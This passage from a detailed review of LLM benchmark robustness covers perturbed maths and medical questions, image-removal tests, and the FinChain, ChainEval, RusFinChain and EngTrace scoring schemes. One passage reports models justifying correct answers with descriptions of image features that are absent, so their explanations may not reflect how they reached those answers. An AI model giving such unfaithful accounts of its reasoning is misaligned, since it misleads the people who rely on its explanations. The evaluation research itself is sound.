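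Not every addition is clearly irrelevant, though. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer, $60, ignores the donation. But people usually attach a condition to a question only when they think it matters, so it's understandable to answer $39, the difference in cost between the loaves and the muffins kept.

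### Chance and larger numbers

The drops from changing the numbers are much smaller, and it is less clear that they are real. Phi-3-mini's scores on the 50 altered sets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated its original score of 85.0% as a fixed number and tested whether the average of the 50 sets differed from it. The standard error of that average is only about 0.4 points (2.9 ÷ √50), so a gap of 4.3 points looks very large by comparison.

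But the originals are only one set of 100 questions. If their score is treated as one more draw, it lies 4.3 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and about one set in 14 would score that high by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results lose statistical significance when the original score is treated this way.

The original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to contain easy numbers, every model will do better on them.

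This seems to be part of what happened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals. They retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions, and only eight showed a significant change.

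The researchers measured the effect of large numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question, so that 44 and 58 together count as about 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4. Once they controlled for this total, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. Arithmetic errors matter in accounting, but they are a different weakness from misunderstanding the problem and can be fixed with a calculator.

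A non-significant result on 100 templates doesn't show that a drop is zero, and all the models in the retest were small and already old. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest the questions with irrelevant additions. The drops on those questions are far too large to be chance, so they remain the stronger evidence of a weakness in the models of 2024.

### Removing the correct option

In medicine, researchers have mostly altered the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

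| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table give different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, and only the table's figures fit the models' scores. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

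The two versions require slightly different reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same and that a model that truly reasons should therefore do equally well on both. In the original chlamydia question, a model only has to judge that chlamydia fits the patient better than lupus, tuberculosis or syphilis. With chlamydia removed, it has to judge that each of the other three fits badly enough to reject. This is harder, especially when a question asks for the best next step and the second-best step is also reasonable. That may be why a third of the altered questions did not pass the clinician's check.

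A useful control would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers". If scores fell on that version too, the phrase itself would be causing some of the drop. Physicians' scores on the altered questions would also be a helpful comparison, but the study included no human participants.

The sample of 68 questions is also small. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right after the change. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). If seven got worse and one got better, the figure is about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The published confidence intervals don't help much, because their endpoints are all whole multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, as if they were calculated from 74 questions. The four weaker models each got at least 18 fewer questions right, and those drops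 are too large for these problems to matter.

### The same test on newer models

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, used a similar alteration on a much larger scale. They took about 3,150 questions from MedQA and two other sources and gave models seven versions of each:

- the original
- the correct option always in position D
- options without letters
- options with Roman numerals
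- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer
- no options at all, so that the model had to write its own answer

The "None" version caused the largest drop in models of every size. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the best of the eleven models, scored 64.1% on it and between 80.8% and 90.6% on the other six versions. The drop therefore persisted in models released in 2025 and was larger than the drops Bedi and colleagues found in reasoning models. However, GPT-5-mini ran at a low reasoning setting to save money, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of it, so the size of the drop today is uncertain.

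Defective questions could also account for much of the drop. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that made no sense without their options, which should have excluded many that ask for the best of several reasonable choices. But this filter is weaker than having a clinician check every altered question. Suppose 32% of the altered questions, the share that failed the check in the smaller study, still had another defensible answer, and a model always chose it. If the model was 90% accurate on the rest, it would score 0.9 × 68%, or about 61%, close to GPT-5-mini's result. The true share of defective questions is probably lower because of the filter, but the inference depends heavily on that share.

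The researchers also measure reliability by the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. For GPT-5-mini it is 58.0%, compared with an average accuracy of 84.4%. Most of this gap comes from the hardest version, "None", because the share can't exceed the model's score on that version, which was 64.1%. When GPT-5-mini got the "None" version of a question right, it nearly always got the other six right too. Smaller models were more broadly unstable, and extra training on medical text did not make them more reliable.

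### Taking away the evidence

A more direct test for shortcuts is to remove the information a question depends on, because a model that still does well must be using something else. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three of the most reliable models only the answer options, without the question. The models typically scored 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The options may have been in the models' training data, or the models may have relied on a style that correct answers tend to share. Either way, models can earn part of their ordinary score on these benchmarks without reading about the patient.

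Other researchers have removed the images from questions based on cases in two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on those from *NEJM*. The model may have answered some of these legitimately, since a patient's age and history can be enough for a diagnosis. So the researchers picked out *NEJM* questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

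They then replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%, which is good evidence that its earlier success depended on the original set of options. With images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%. The new wrong options must have been easier to rule out with the image, so replacing them changed the difficulty of the questions as well as removing the cue.

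GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a question about a missing X-ray, but it scores far below guessing on final-answer accuracy.

In another test, the researchers changed the relevant facts by replacing each image with one that supported a different option, while leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models probably made many of these errors because they associated the text with the original answer. But the written history still described the original patient, and a careful doctor might also hesitate when a history and a scan point to different diagnoses.

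The researchers read the models' explanations and found correct answers supported by descriptions of features that were not in the image. This raises doubts about whether the explanations reflect how the models reached their answers, as well as how accurately the models interpret images.

### Familiar cues that mislead

Some researchers write new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 such questions. One describes a patient who has no brain and includes details that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal. In response to another question, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a type of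 cuff that does not exist. About half the questions include the option of seeking more information, which is often what a doctor should do.

This study does compare the models with people. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The questions were evidently hard for people too, but the models did worse, even though models of the time matched physicians on ordinary medical exams. This supports the idea that familiar cues mislead models in particular. However, five physicians is a small group, and the best-performing models date from 2024 or early 2025.

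Kim and colleagues also looked for defects among the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, and found no systematic flaws. This check is weak because those 20 questions may not be unusual. If all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician had a 66% chance of answering each one correctly, chance alone would still produce about 22 questions that most physicians got wrong. A defective question could easily be among the other 80.

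Programs can now produce misleading versions of test questions automatically. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes dynamic red-teaming as a way to reveal weaknesses that static benchmarks may miss. In this method, AI agents repeatedly alter clinical test cases to find versions that a model handles badly. This helps find faults before patients encounter them. But the failure rate depends on how hard the agents search, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would fail on the ordinary variation between patients.

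### What a stable answer leaves open

Changing a question exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer to the new version. A model that finds its divisor in the Garmin table by looking for dollar signs will give the right answer whatever the numbers are. The model that guessed a formula for the longest tour through points on a circle would presumably be right for any even number of points. Evaluators therefore need some idea of which shortcut a model might be using to design a test for it.

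A stable answer can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age between runs by a few days, which makes no clinical difference. On 8 of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs. Across the whole set, the best models' answers were more consistent than accurate.

When an answer does change, the score alone seldom shows why. Długosz and colleagues tried to find out by giving their eight models worked examples in different formats. Google's small model gemma-2b, Microsoft's phi-2 and Llama-3-8B had all shown a significant drop in the original test. Gemma-2b's drop was no longer significant when the examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Phi-2's was no longer significant when it wrote code, which suggests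 trouble with arithmetic. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer in the new formats. The researchers regard their explanations as hypotheses.

Occasionally an evaluator can identify the error from the wrong answer alone, as with 185 kiwis, which is the correct total minus the five small ones. A wrong choice among four options is much less informative. A model that picks syphilis over "None of the other answers" may have ignored the urine culture, lacked a piece of medical knowledge, or simply been biased against options of that form. An evaluator has to look at the steps to tell which. For calculations, a symbolic template makes this easier because it computes the correct intermediate values along with each new answer.

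## Matching a model's steps to a computed solution in finance

Xie and colleagues built FinChain, the finance benchmark with the 5% tolerance, entirely from symbolic templates. For instance, a template for compound interest draws values for the principal, interest rate and number of years. The template's code also computes each step, so an evaluator can check a model's steps without paying an expert to solve each question.

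### How FinChain generates questions

FinChain covers 58 topics in 12 areas of finance, from corporate finance to cryptocurrency. Each topic has five templates, ranging from easy ones with two steps to an advanced one with about four. Ten draws from each of the 290 templates give 2,900 test cases.

ChatGPT drafted ten templates for each topic, and the researchers kept five. Ten finance experts then all checked the same 20 templates as a trial, and a single expert checked each of the other 270. They found and corrected faults in 29 templates. Most of the faults concerned units, rounding or clarity, but five templates used the wrong formula and three had errors in the mathematics. A mistake in a template is worse than one in an ordinary answer key because it recurs in every question the template generates. Most templates had only one reviewer, so a few mistakes probably remain.

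The new numbers limit memorisation, since a model can't recall the answer to a question that did not exist when it was trained. MBZUAI's *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university that led the work, makes the stronger claim that leaks into training data don't affect FinChain. That is true of the answers but not of the templates, which are public. A developer could train a model on thousands of questions generated from them, and it would learn 290 procedures that might not carry over to other financial work. IEEE BigData's *FinReason Cup*, a 2026 competition that builds on FinChain, makes this harder by adding hidden evaluation.

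### The ChainEval score

Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into an account that pays 5% a year, compounded annually, for three years, and then pays 20% tax on the interest. The question is how much interest the saver keeps. The reference solution has three steps:

- 10,000 × 1.05³ = 11,576.25
- 11,576.25 − 10,000 = 1,576.25
- 1,576.25 × 0.8 = 1,261.00

Xie and colleagues compare a response with these reference steps using a score called ChainEval. A sentence encoder turns the text of each step into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists gives a text score between 0 and 1. A separate check gives 1 if the value in the model's step is within 5% of that in the reference step, and 0 otherwise. ChainEval multiplies the two results, so a pair of steps gets credit only if both the words and the numbers agree.

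The evaluation also has to match the model's steps to those in the computed solution, because the model may divide the work differently. It uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition for aligning two sequences that run at different speeds. *Metrics for time series*, part of the documentation for the Python library pyts, defines an alignment as a path of pairs that starts with the first item of both sequences and ends with the last item of both. Each move goes forward by one item in one sequence or in both. Each pair has a score for how much its items differ, and the algorithm finds the path with the lowest total score.

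The final score combines the alignment with the same 5% check on the final answer:

step score = 1 − (total cost of the path ÷ number of pairs on the path)

ChainEval = 0.9 × step score + 0.1 × final answer

Xie and colleagues do not define the cost of a single pair in the main text or the appendix. The natural reading is 1 minus the pair's credit, which keeps the step score between 0 and 1. With that definition and a text similarity of 0.9 for every pair, six possible responses to the savings question would score as follows.

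| Response | Values in its steps | Step score | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same steps as the reference | 11,576.25; 1,576.25; 1,261.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Simple interest instead of compound | 11,500; 1,500; 1,200 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Correct, with the growth factor as an extra step | 1.157625; 11,576.25; 1,576.25; 1,261.00 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Slip in the last step | 11,576.25; 1,576.25; 1,161.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
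| Correct, all in one step | 1,261.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Two digits swapped in the first step | 11,756.25; 1,756.25; 1,405.00 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The simple-interest response adds 5% of the original $10,000 each year and leaves out interest on interest. Despite this conceptual error, its three values are off by only 0.7%, 4.8% and 4.8%, so it passes every check and scores the same as a correct response. The response with a slip at the end uses the right method but scores 0.54. Its first two pairs each get a penalty of 0.1 and its last gets a penalty of 1, so its step score is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6, and it gets no credit for the answer.

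FinChain's instructions for template reviewers use this mistake, applying simple interest in a compound-interest problem, as their example of a wrong formula. A reviewer would have rejected a template for an error that ChainEval can miss in a response.

Better-chosen numbers would largely solve the problem. Over ten years, the compound interest is $6,288.95 and the simple interest is $5,000, which is about a fifth too low and fails the check. A template could compute the results of common wrong formulas and discard any draw where one of them is too close to the right answer. A tolerance of 1% would also help. The simple-interest response would then fail on two steps and on the answer, and would score 0.27.

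The alignment also penalizes correct responses whose steps are divided differently from the reference's. MBZUAI explains that dynamic time warping lets the score handle a model that splits one step into three or combines three into one. It does pair the steps, but every pair on the path counts towards the score. If a model writes out the growth factor, 1.157625, it loses a full point because that correct value matches nothing in the reference. A correct one-line response scores lower than a response with a wrong answer. ChainEval therefore partly measures how closely a model's layout resembles the reference solution. Some engineering benchmarks avoid this by checking only for a few key intermediate quantities anywhere in the response.

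### What the models scored

Xie and colleagues tested 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most of the leading companies' models scored about 65 to 67 out of 100 on ChainEval. GPT-5-mini came first with 67.17, ahead of the larger GPT-5 with 66.57. GPT-4.1 gave the most correct final answers, while GPT-5-mini's steps matched the references best. Two small open models came fairly close. Mathstral, trained for mathematics, scored 59.87, and Fin-R1, trained for finance, scored 58.14. MetaMath, another small mathematics model, scored only 7.93.

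All the models did worse on the advanced problems. As expected, final-answer accuracy fell faster than ChainEval scores as problems got harder, since a model that goes wrong only at the end still gets credit for its earlier steps.

Responses can lose marks even when their reasoning is correct, so a score of 67 doesn't mean that a third of the reasoning was wrong. GPT-5-mini averaged 67, but a hand check of 200 questions found no errors in 80.5% of its responses. If it also averaged about 67 on those questions, its error-free responses averaged at most 83, even if all the others scored zero. They therefore lost at least a sixth of the marks, presumably for wording and layout.

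Even a model with perfect reasoning would score much higher on final answers than on reasoning, so this gap is weak evidence that a model reached right answers through faulty steps. MBZUAI reports the gap for several models and takes it as a sign that they did. The hand check is better evidence. Mathstral gave correct final answers to 51% of a random 200 questions, but only 23.5% of its hand-checked responses were free of errors. Even if these were two different samples, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, so many of its correct answers probably came in responses that contained an error.

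However, some of those flaws may not be real. In one published example of a computational error, GPT-5-mini multiplied 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and got 6,693,751.51, which is correct. The reference total of about 6.68 million is what you get by rounding the factor to 1.86, and the model's figure is within 0.2% of it. In another example, GPT-5-mini got the opposite sign from FinChain's reference because it calculated a change as new minus old, while the reference calculated old minus new. The reference solution to the Garmin question also uses new minus old. GPT-5-mini's true error rate may therefore be lower than the reported 19.5%.

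### How much depends on reading the response

Before a program can score a response, it has to split the text into steps and find the value of each. The first version of ChainEval used fixed rules that looked for phrases such as "Step 2", and it scored only the steps. Xie and colleagues later added the final answer to the score and used GPT-4.1 to split responses that the rules couldn't handle and to extract the final answers.

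They published results from both versions for five models on 200 random questions, a smaller set they used because xAI's Grok 4 Heavy cost about $0.50 a question. Both versions seem to use the same responses, since a separate measure of the responses' overlap with the reference text is identical to two decimal places for all five models.

| Model | Final answers correct | ChainEval, first version | ChainEval, later version |
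|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 81.0% | 61.99 | 65.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | 58.47 | 67.92 |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 60.60 | 68.42 |
| Mathstral | 51.0% | 57.15 | 64.02 |
| Fin-R1 | 34.0% | 57.67 | 56.44 |

Grok 4 Heavy fell from first place to third. Adding the final answer to the score explains little of the change, because without it GPT-5 still has a later step score of about 68 and Gemini about 67. The likely cause is the new way of splitting responses, which moved some scores by far more than the two points that separate most of the leading models. Final answers would be more useful to a firm choosing between Grok 4 Heavy and Mathstral, because the later version puts Grok less than two points ahead, although it answered 81% of the questions correctly and Mathstral 51%.

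Reading errors may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 28.97% on FinChain's final answers. It scored 83.2% on *FinanceReasoning* (2025), another benchmark of financial calculations. The questions differ, but FinChain's are mostly textbook problems with two to four steps, which R1 should be able to solve.

R1 writes at length before it answers, and Xie and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A response that reaches the limit stops before the final answer. GPT-4.1, which extracts the answers, is instructed to copy the last number in the text, so it would record whatever figure R1 had just written. This rule can also produce the wrong answer from a complete response. If a model ended with "the saver keeps $1,261.00 after 3 years", GPT-4.1 would record 3.

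R1's responses shared much less wording with the reference solutions than those of DeepSeek's other models, which is consistent with the program scoring long stretches of exploratory text. But the hand check of six models did not include R1, so the cause is unconfirmed. A rerun with a higher limit would help identify it.

### How well ChainEval agrees with experts

To validate the score, Xie and colleagues had finance experts rate 100 responses, made up of five models' answers to the same 20 questions. The experts saw the reference solutions and rated each response's reasoning and final answer separately, from 1 to 5. The two ratings had a Spearman correlation above 0.94, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. The researchers conclude that coherent reasoning typically leads to accurate answers.

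The five models ranged from GPT-5 to MetaMath, and mixing strong and weak models raises the correlation, so the 0.94 is not enough reason to skip checking the steps. Suppose a strong model gets 4 or 5 on both scales and a weak one gets 1 or 2, with each score equally likely and the two ratings unrelated within each model's responses. With equal numbers of responses from the two models, the overall correlation is still 0.90. The model with better reasoning also gives better answers, but the correlation can't be used to judge whether a particular right answer from either model has good reasoning behind it. For the same reason, the 0.94 is comparable with correlations from other fields only if the mix of models was similar. The experts could also see the reference answer, so a wrong answer may have lowered their opinion of the steps.

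ChainEval's scores had a correlation of 0.655 with the experts' reasoning ratings, compared with 0.434 for ROUGE-L, an older measure of shared wording, and 0.94 for the experts' answer ratings. The published comparison omits the most obvious alternative, an automatic check of the final answer alone. If such a check even roughly matched the experts' answer ratings, it would predict reasoning quality on these 100 responses better than ChainEval does.

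The researchers used the same 100 responses to choose the weights and to compare tolerances. Without the final answer, the correlation was 0.640, so including it made little difference. The step score's correlation was highest at a tolerance of 5%, but it was still 0.60 at 1% and 0.59 at 75%, a tolerance that would accept 400 when the correct value is 1,261. The correlation changes little even when wrong numbers are accepted, which suggests that the sample mainly separates strong models from weak ones. The sample therefore gives little support for choosing 5% over 1%, and a 1% tolerance would have caught the simple-interest error.

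### RusFinChain's gradual scoring

*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) applied the same approach to Russian finance, with 5,280 questions on 172 topics. About half the templates come from a textbook that university students had used for several years. Arabov kept a version of the original score for comparison, but loosened the tolerance for steps to 15%, and added two new ways of scoring.

One replaces the pass-or-fail check of each number with credit that falls gradually as the error grows:

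credit = exp(−δ² ÷ 2σ²)

Here δ is the relative error, and σ sets how quickly the credit falls. Arabov uses σ = 0.15 for steps and 0.05 for the final answer. The other change compares every step in the response with every step in the reference and gives most weight to the closest matches. A model therefore no longer loses marks for doing the steps in a different order.

Gradual credit barely penalizes the simple-interest response. Its two worst steps still get about 0.95 of the credit for their numbers, and its final answer gets 0.63. The pass-or-fail checks do no better at catching the error. Arabov gives typical ranges for the random numbers, such as rates of 2% to 8% and periods of 1 to 10 years. With whole-number rates and annual compounding, these ranges give 70 combinations. If the question asks for the final balance, simple interest comes within 5% of the right answer in 52 of them,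 including the seven one-year cases where simple and compound interest give the same result, and within 15% in 69.

A similar error appears among the real responses that Arabov published. The question asks for the real return on an investment that earns 12.33% when inflation is 4.55%. Dividing 1.1233 by 1.0455 correctly gives a real return of 7.44%. The model used a common approximation, subtracting inflation from the return, and got 7.78%, which is 4.6% off. Arabov lists this answer as wrong, along with a tax bill of 25,705 rubles instead of 25,805.26, but both should have passed under the benchmark's 5% rule.

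The reference solutions need checking too. An illustrative solution in Arabov's paper gives 50,000 × 1.01875⁸ as 58,123.45 instead of 58,011.08, although Arabov argues that the solutions are guaranteed to be consistent because code computes them.

Arabov tested eight small open models. They scored 0.65 on a measure of how many steps matched the reference, but only 29% of their final answers were correct. Arabov calls this a reasoning gap and attributes it mainly to failures in the final calculation. A simpler explanation is that errors at single steps compound, as they do in longer problems. The questions have 2.9 steps on average, and if each step were right 65% of the time, every step would be right about 29% of the time (0.65^2.9). The close match is partly luck. On the easiest questions, which have two steps, the same calculation predicts 52% but the models got 37% right, so failures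 in the final calculation may well account for some of that gap.

Arabov also reports that the new scores correlate better with correct final answers, at up to 0.48 compared with 0.39 for the pass-or-fail version. This is weak evidence that the scores measure reasoning, because a step score that agreed perfectly with the final answer would add no information. The most interesting responses are those where the two disagree, and only an independent judgment of the steps can show whether a score rates those responses well. Arabov has begun a pilot study in which three finance experts rate 200 responses for correctness, completeness and clarity.

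## Checking intermediate quantities in engineering problems

Several of FinChain's researchers also worked on *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering calculations. *EngTrace* at first gave credit for a step only if its wording resembled a reference step and its number was within 2%. The best of eleven models got 63% of final answers right, but none scored above 19.3% on steps. The researchers described the models as "right for the wrong reasons". They later dropped step matching.

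The researchers then had GPT-4o review 4,118 mismatches between Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and the reference steps. It classed 74% of them as valid work that took a different path or used different wording, so most of the apparent reasoning failures came from the scoring method. GPT-4o may have accepted too many mismatches as valid. When the researchers later tried three newer models as judges, each accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it reviewed from four of the five models tested.

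The October 2026 version checks whether the right quantities appear anywhere in a response instead of aligning its steps with a reference. Its final-answer check is also more accurate. On 281 responses, it agreed with experts 98.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the check used with step matching. This probably explains part of the large rise in final-answer scores. The best of 27 models scored 65.4% in the previous version, while ten of the eleven models in the new version score about 90% or more. The models and many of the questions also changed, and most models now have a response limit eight times as long.

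### Templates and their reviewers

The new version has 150 symbolic templates, 30 each for chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template generates 15 questions, for a total of 2,250. In 92 of the templates, both the numbers and the solution method vary between questions, because some values put the problem in a different physical regime where another equation applies.

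Three experts in each branch reviewed its templates. To test the reviewers, Gull and colleagues planted 20 defects in real templates, four per branch: a wrong constant, a wrong unit conversion, a flipped sign and a wrong printed result. One altered civil engineering template, for example, calculated the effective stress in soil by adding the water pressure to the total stress instead of subtracting it. Agreement between reviewers is hard to interpret without such a test. In the first round, the civil and industrial experts approved every template, which could mean that the templates were sound or that the reviewers were lenient.

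### Four measures applied to a chemical reactor

One of the templates is for calculating the volume of a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a tank in which chemicals flow in, mix and react while the product flows out. Colorado State University's *Reactor Design and Analysis* includes an exercise of this kind. Reactants E and F enter at 432 litres a minute, and the reaction uses up E at a rate of 6.1 × E × F² moles per litre per second, where E and F are their concentrations in moles per litre.

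Suppose that E enters at 1.00 mol/L and leaves at 0.20, and that F leaves at 0.50. The tank is well mixed, so the concentrations inside it are the same as at the outlet. A reference solution would be:

- Flow: 432 ÷ 60 = 7.2 L/s
- E used up: 7.2 × (1.00 − 0.20) = 5.76 mol/s
- Reaction rate: 6.1 × 0.20 × 0.50² = 0.305 mol/L per second
- Volume: 5.76 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 18.9 L

Suppose a model gets the first two lines right, then swaps two digits in the reaction rate, writing 0.350 instead of 0.305, but still divides by the correct value and answers 18.9 L.

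The answer check accepts 18.9. It allows an error of about 0.2%, or one unit in the last digit shown, and gives half credit when only part of an answer is right.

The four calculated values are the milestones, which EngTrace defines as the quantities that the reference solution computes and the question doesn't give, including the final result. A program searches the whole response for each value, in any order, with a tolerance of 0.5% and an allowance for changes of unit such as litres to cubic metres. If the program doesn't find a milestone, a model judge decides whether the response reached it in another form, didn't need it, or missed it. The response then gets credit only if it reached the milestone in another form. All four milestones appear in this response, including 0.305 in the last line, so its coverage is 4/4.

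A separate arithmetic check recalculates every calculation it can read and flags any result that isn't correctly rounded. It would flag 6.1 × 0.20 × 0.50² = 0.350. To measure consistency, the researchers also count the templates on which a model answers all 15 questions correctly. The four measures are:

- final-answer accuracy = (correct answers + ½ × partly correct answers) ÷ all questions
- milestone coverage = milestones reached ÷ milestones in the reference solution, averaged over responses
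- consistency = templates with all 15 answers correct ÷ 150
- arithmetic flag rate = correct answers with at least one flagged calculation ÷ all correct answers

This method avoids two of the problems with FinChain's score. Extra lines of working don't lower the score, and the tighter tolerance would catch the response that used simple interest instead of compound interest, since even its closest value was 0.7% off. The stricter rule for final answers also seems justified. On six templates, many wrong answers differed from the key by between 0.2% and 5%, so FinChain's 5% rule would have accepted them. Three experts examined one example from each template and agreed every time that the question had only one correct answer and the model had missed it.

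### Scores near the ceiling

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Milestone coverage | Coverage without unneeded milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 91.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.6% |
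| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 87.2% |

The first five models are within two points of each other on final answers, and only three of the ten pairs differ significantly. A stronger model would have little room to stand out. GPT-5.4, tested on 450 of the questions as a reference point, scored 99.7% with extended reasoning.

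Some of the remaining errors concern only the form of the answer. Of the 126 answers the check marked wrong for the first five models, at least 24 were within 0.2% of the right value but did not have the digits the question prescribed. GLM-5.3 lost most of its marks because 99 of its responses were empty. Without them, its accuracy would be about 99%. A firm might reasonably prefer GLM-5.3 to a model that answers everything and is wrong 5% of the time.

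Memorised wording doesn't seem to explain the high scores. When the researchers rephrased 275 questions, no model's accuracy changed significantly. The rephrased questions kept the same structure and numbers, though, so a model could still have learned the methods from similar textbook problems.

The ceiling applies only to well-defined calculations. A model could score 99% on calculating reactor volumes and still choose the wrong type of reactor. *Toward Engineering AGI*, a benchmark of engineering design, stresses that designers also have to weigh complex trade-offs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues likewise argue in *EngiBench* that real engineering problems involve uncertainty and context that exam-style questions leave out.

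The models differ more in consistency. The share of templates on which a model answered all 15 questions correctly ranged from 31% to 90%. If gpt-oss-20b's errors fell at random, it would have a perfect record on only about 4% of the templates (0.808¹⁵). Even the lowest share is far above that, so its errors must be concentrated in certain templates. A firm that runs the same few calculations every day could therefore find out which of them the model handles reliably. Fifteen questions are not many for that purpose, though, because a model that is right 95% of the time on a template would still have a 46% chance of getting all 15 right.

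Milestone coverage adds less, since it separates only 15 of the 55 pairs of models, and final-answer accuracy separates all of those and 21 more. Coverage also doesn't give a clear ranking of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 2.3 points on coverage, but by only 0.2 points when milestones that a response did not need are excluded. Gull and colleagues conclude that the two models differ in how closely they follow the reference route, since each nearly always reaches the quantities that its own route requires.

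### Why wrong answers are wrong

Responses with wrong final answers from the last four models in the table still contain 46% to 59% of the milestones. Some of these matches are accidental, because a long response contains many numbers. To estimate how many, the researchers compared the same responses with the milestones of another question from the same template. The responses contained only 10% to 18% of those milestones, so most of the matches with the correct milestones must be real.

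A model that states half the milestones has evidently done part of the work, but its coverage doesn't show what went wrong. In the reactor problem, a model might wrongly use the inlet concentrations to calculate the reaction rate, reaching the first two milestones and missing the last two. A model that used the right concentrations but made a multiplication error and carried it through would also score 2/4, though an engineer would worry much more about the first model.

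Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models to find out why it was wrong. They looked for the most fundamental error first, so an answer counted as a calculation error only if its setup, formula, units and signs were all correct. The table shows the majority verdicts.

| Main error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
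| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Invented value or equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The experts found that almost two thirds of the answers failed only because of a calculation error. In the first version of EngTrace, GPT-4o had classified 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's genuine errors as conceptual and only 14% as calculation errors. The two results cover different models, and GPT-4o classified individual steps, including some in responses with correct answers. The experts' verdicts are still better evidence, because the experts agreed closely with each other. They also looked for conceptual errors first, which should have raised the share of errors they classified as conceptual.

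Calculation errors accounted for 88% of the experts' individual verdicts on easy questions and 57% on advanced ones. The share for errors of formula or principle rose from 3% on easy questions to 28% on advanced ones.

Some further experiments are also consistent with the diagnosis. gpt-oss-20b had the most conceptual errors, and its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.8% when the question included the governing equations, although part of the gain came from fewer unfinished responses. The equations did not help GPT-5.4 mini, whose errors were mostly in calculation, but its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 85.2% to 96.9% when it used extended reasoning before responding, which is off by default.

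GPT-5.4 mini scored no better when it could run Python code for calculations. It ran code on only 18% of the questions, so the experiment shows little about how well the model would do if it had to use code.

### What milestone coverage rewards

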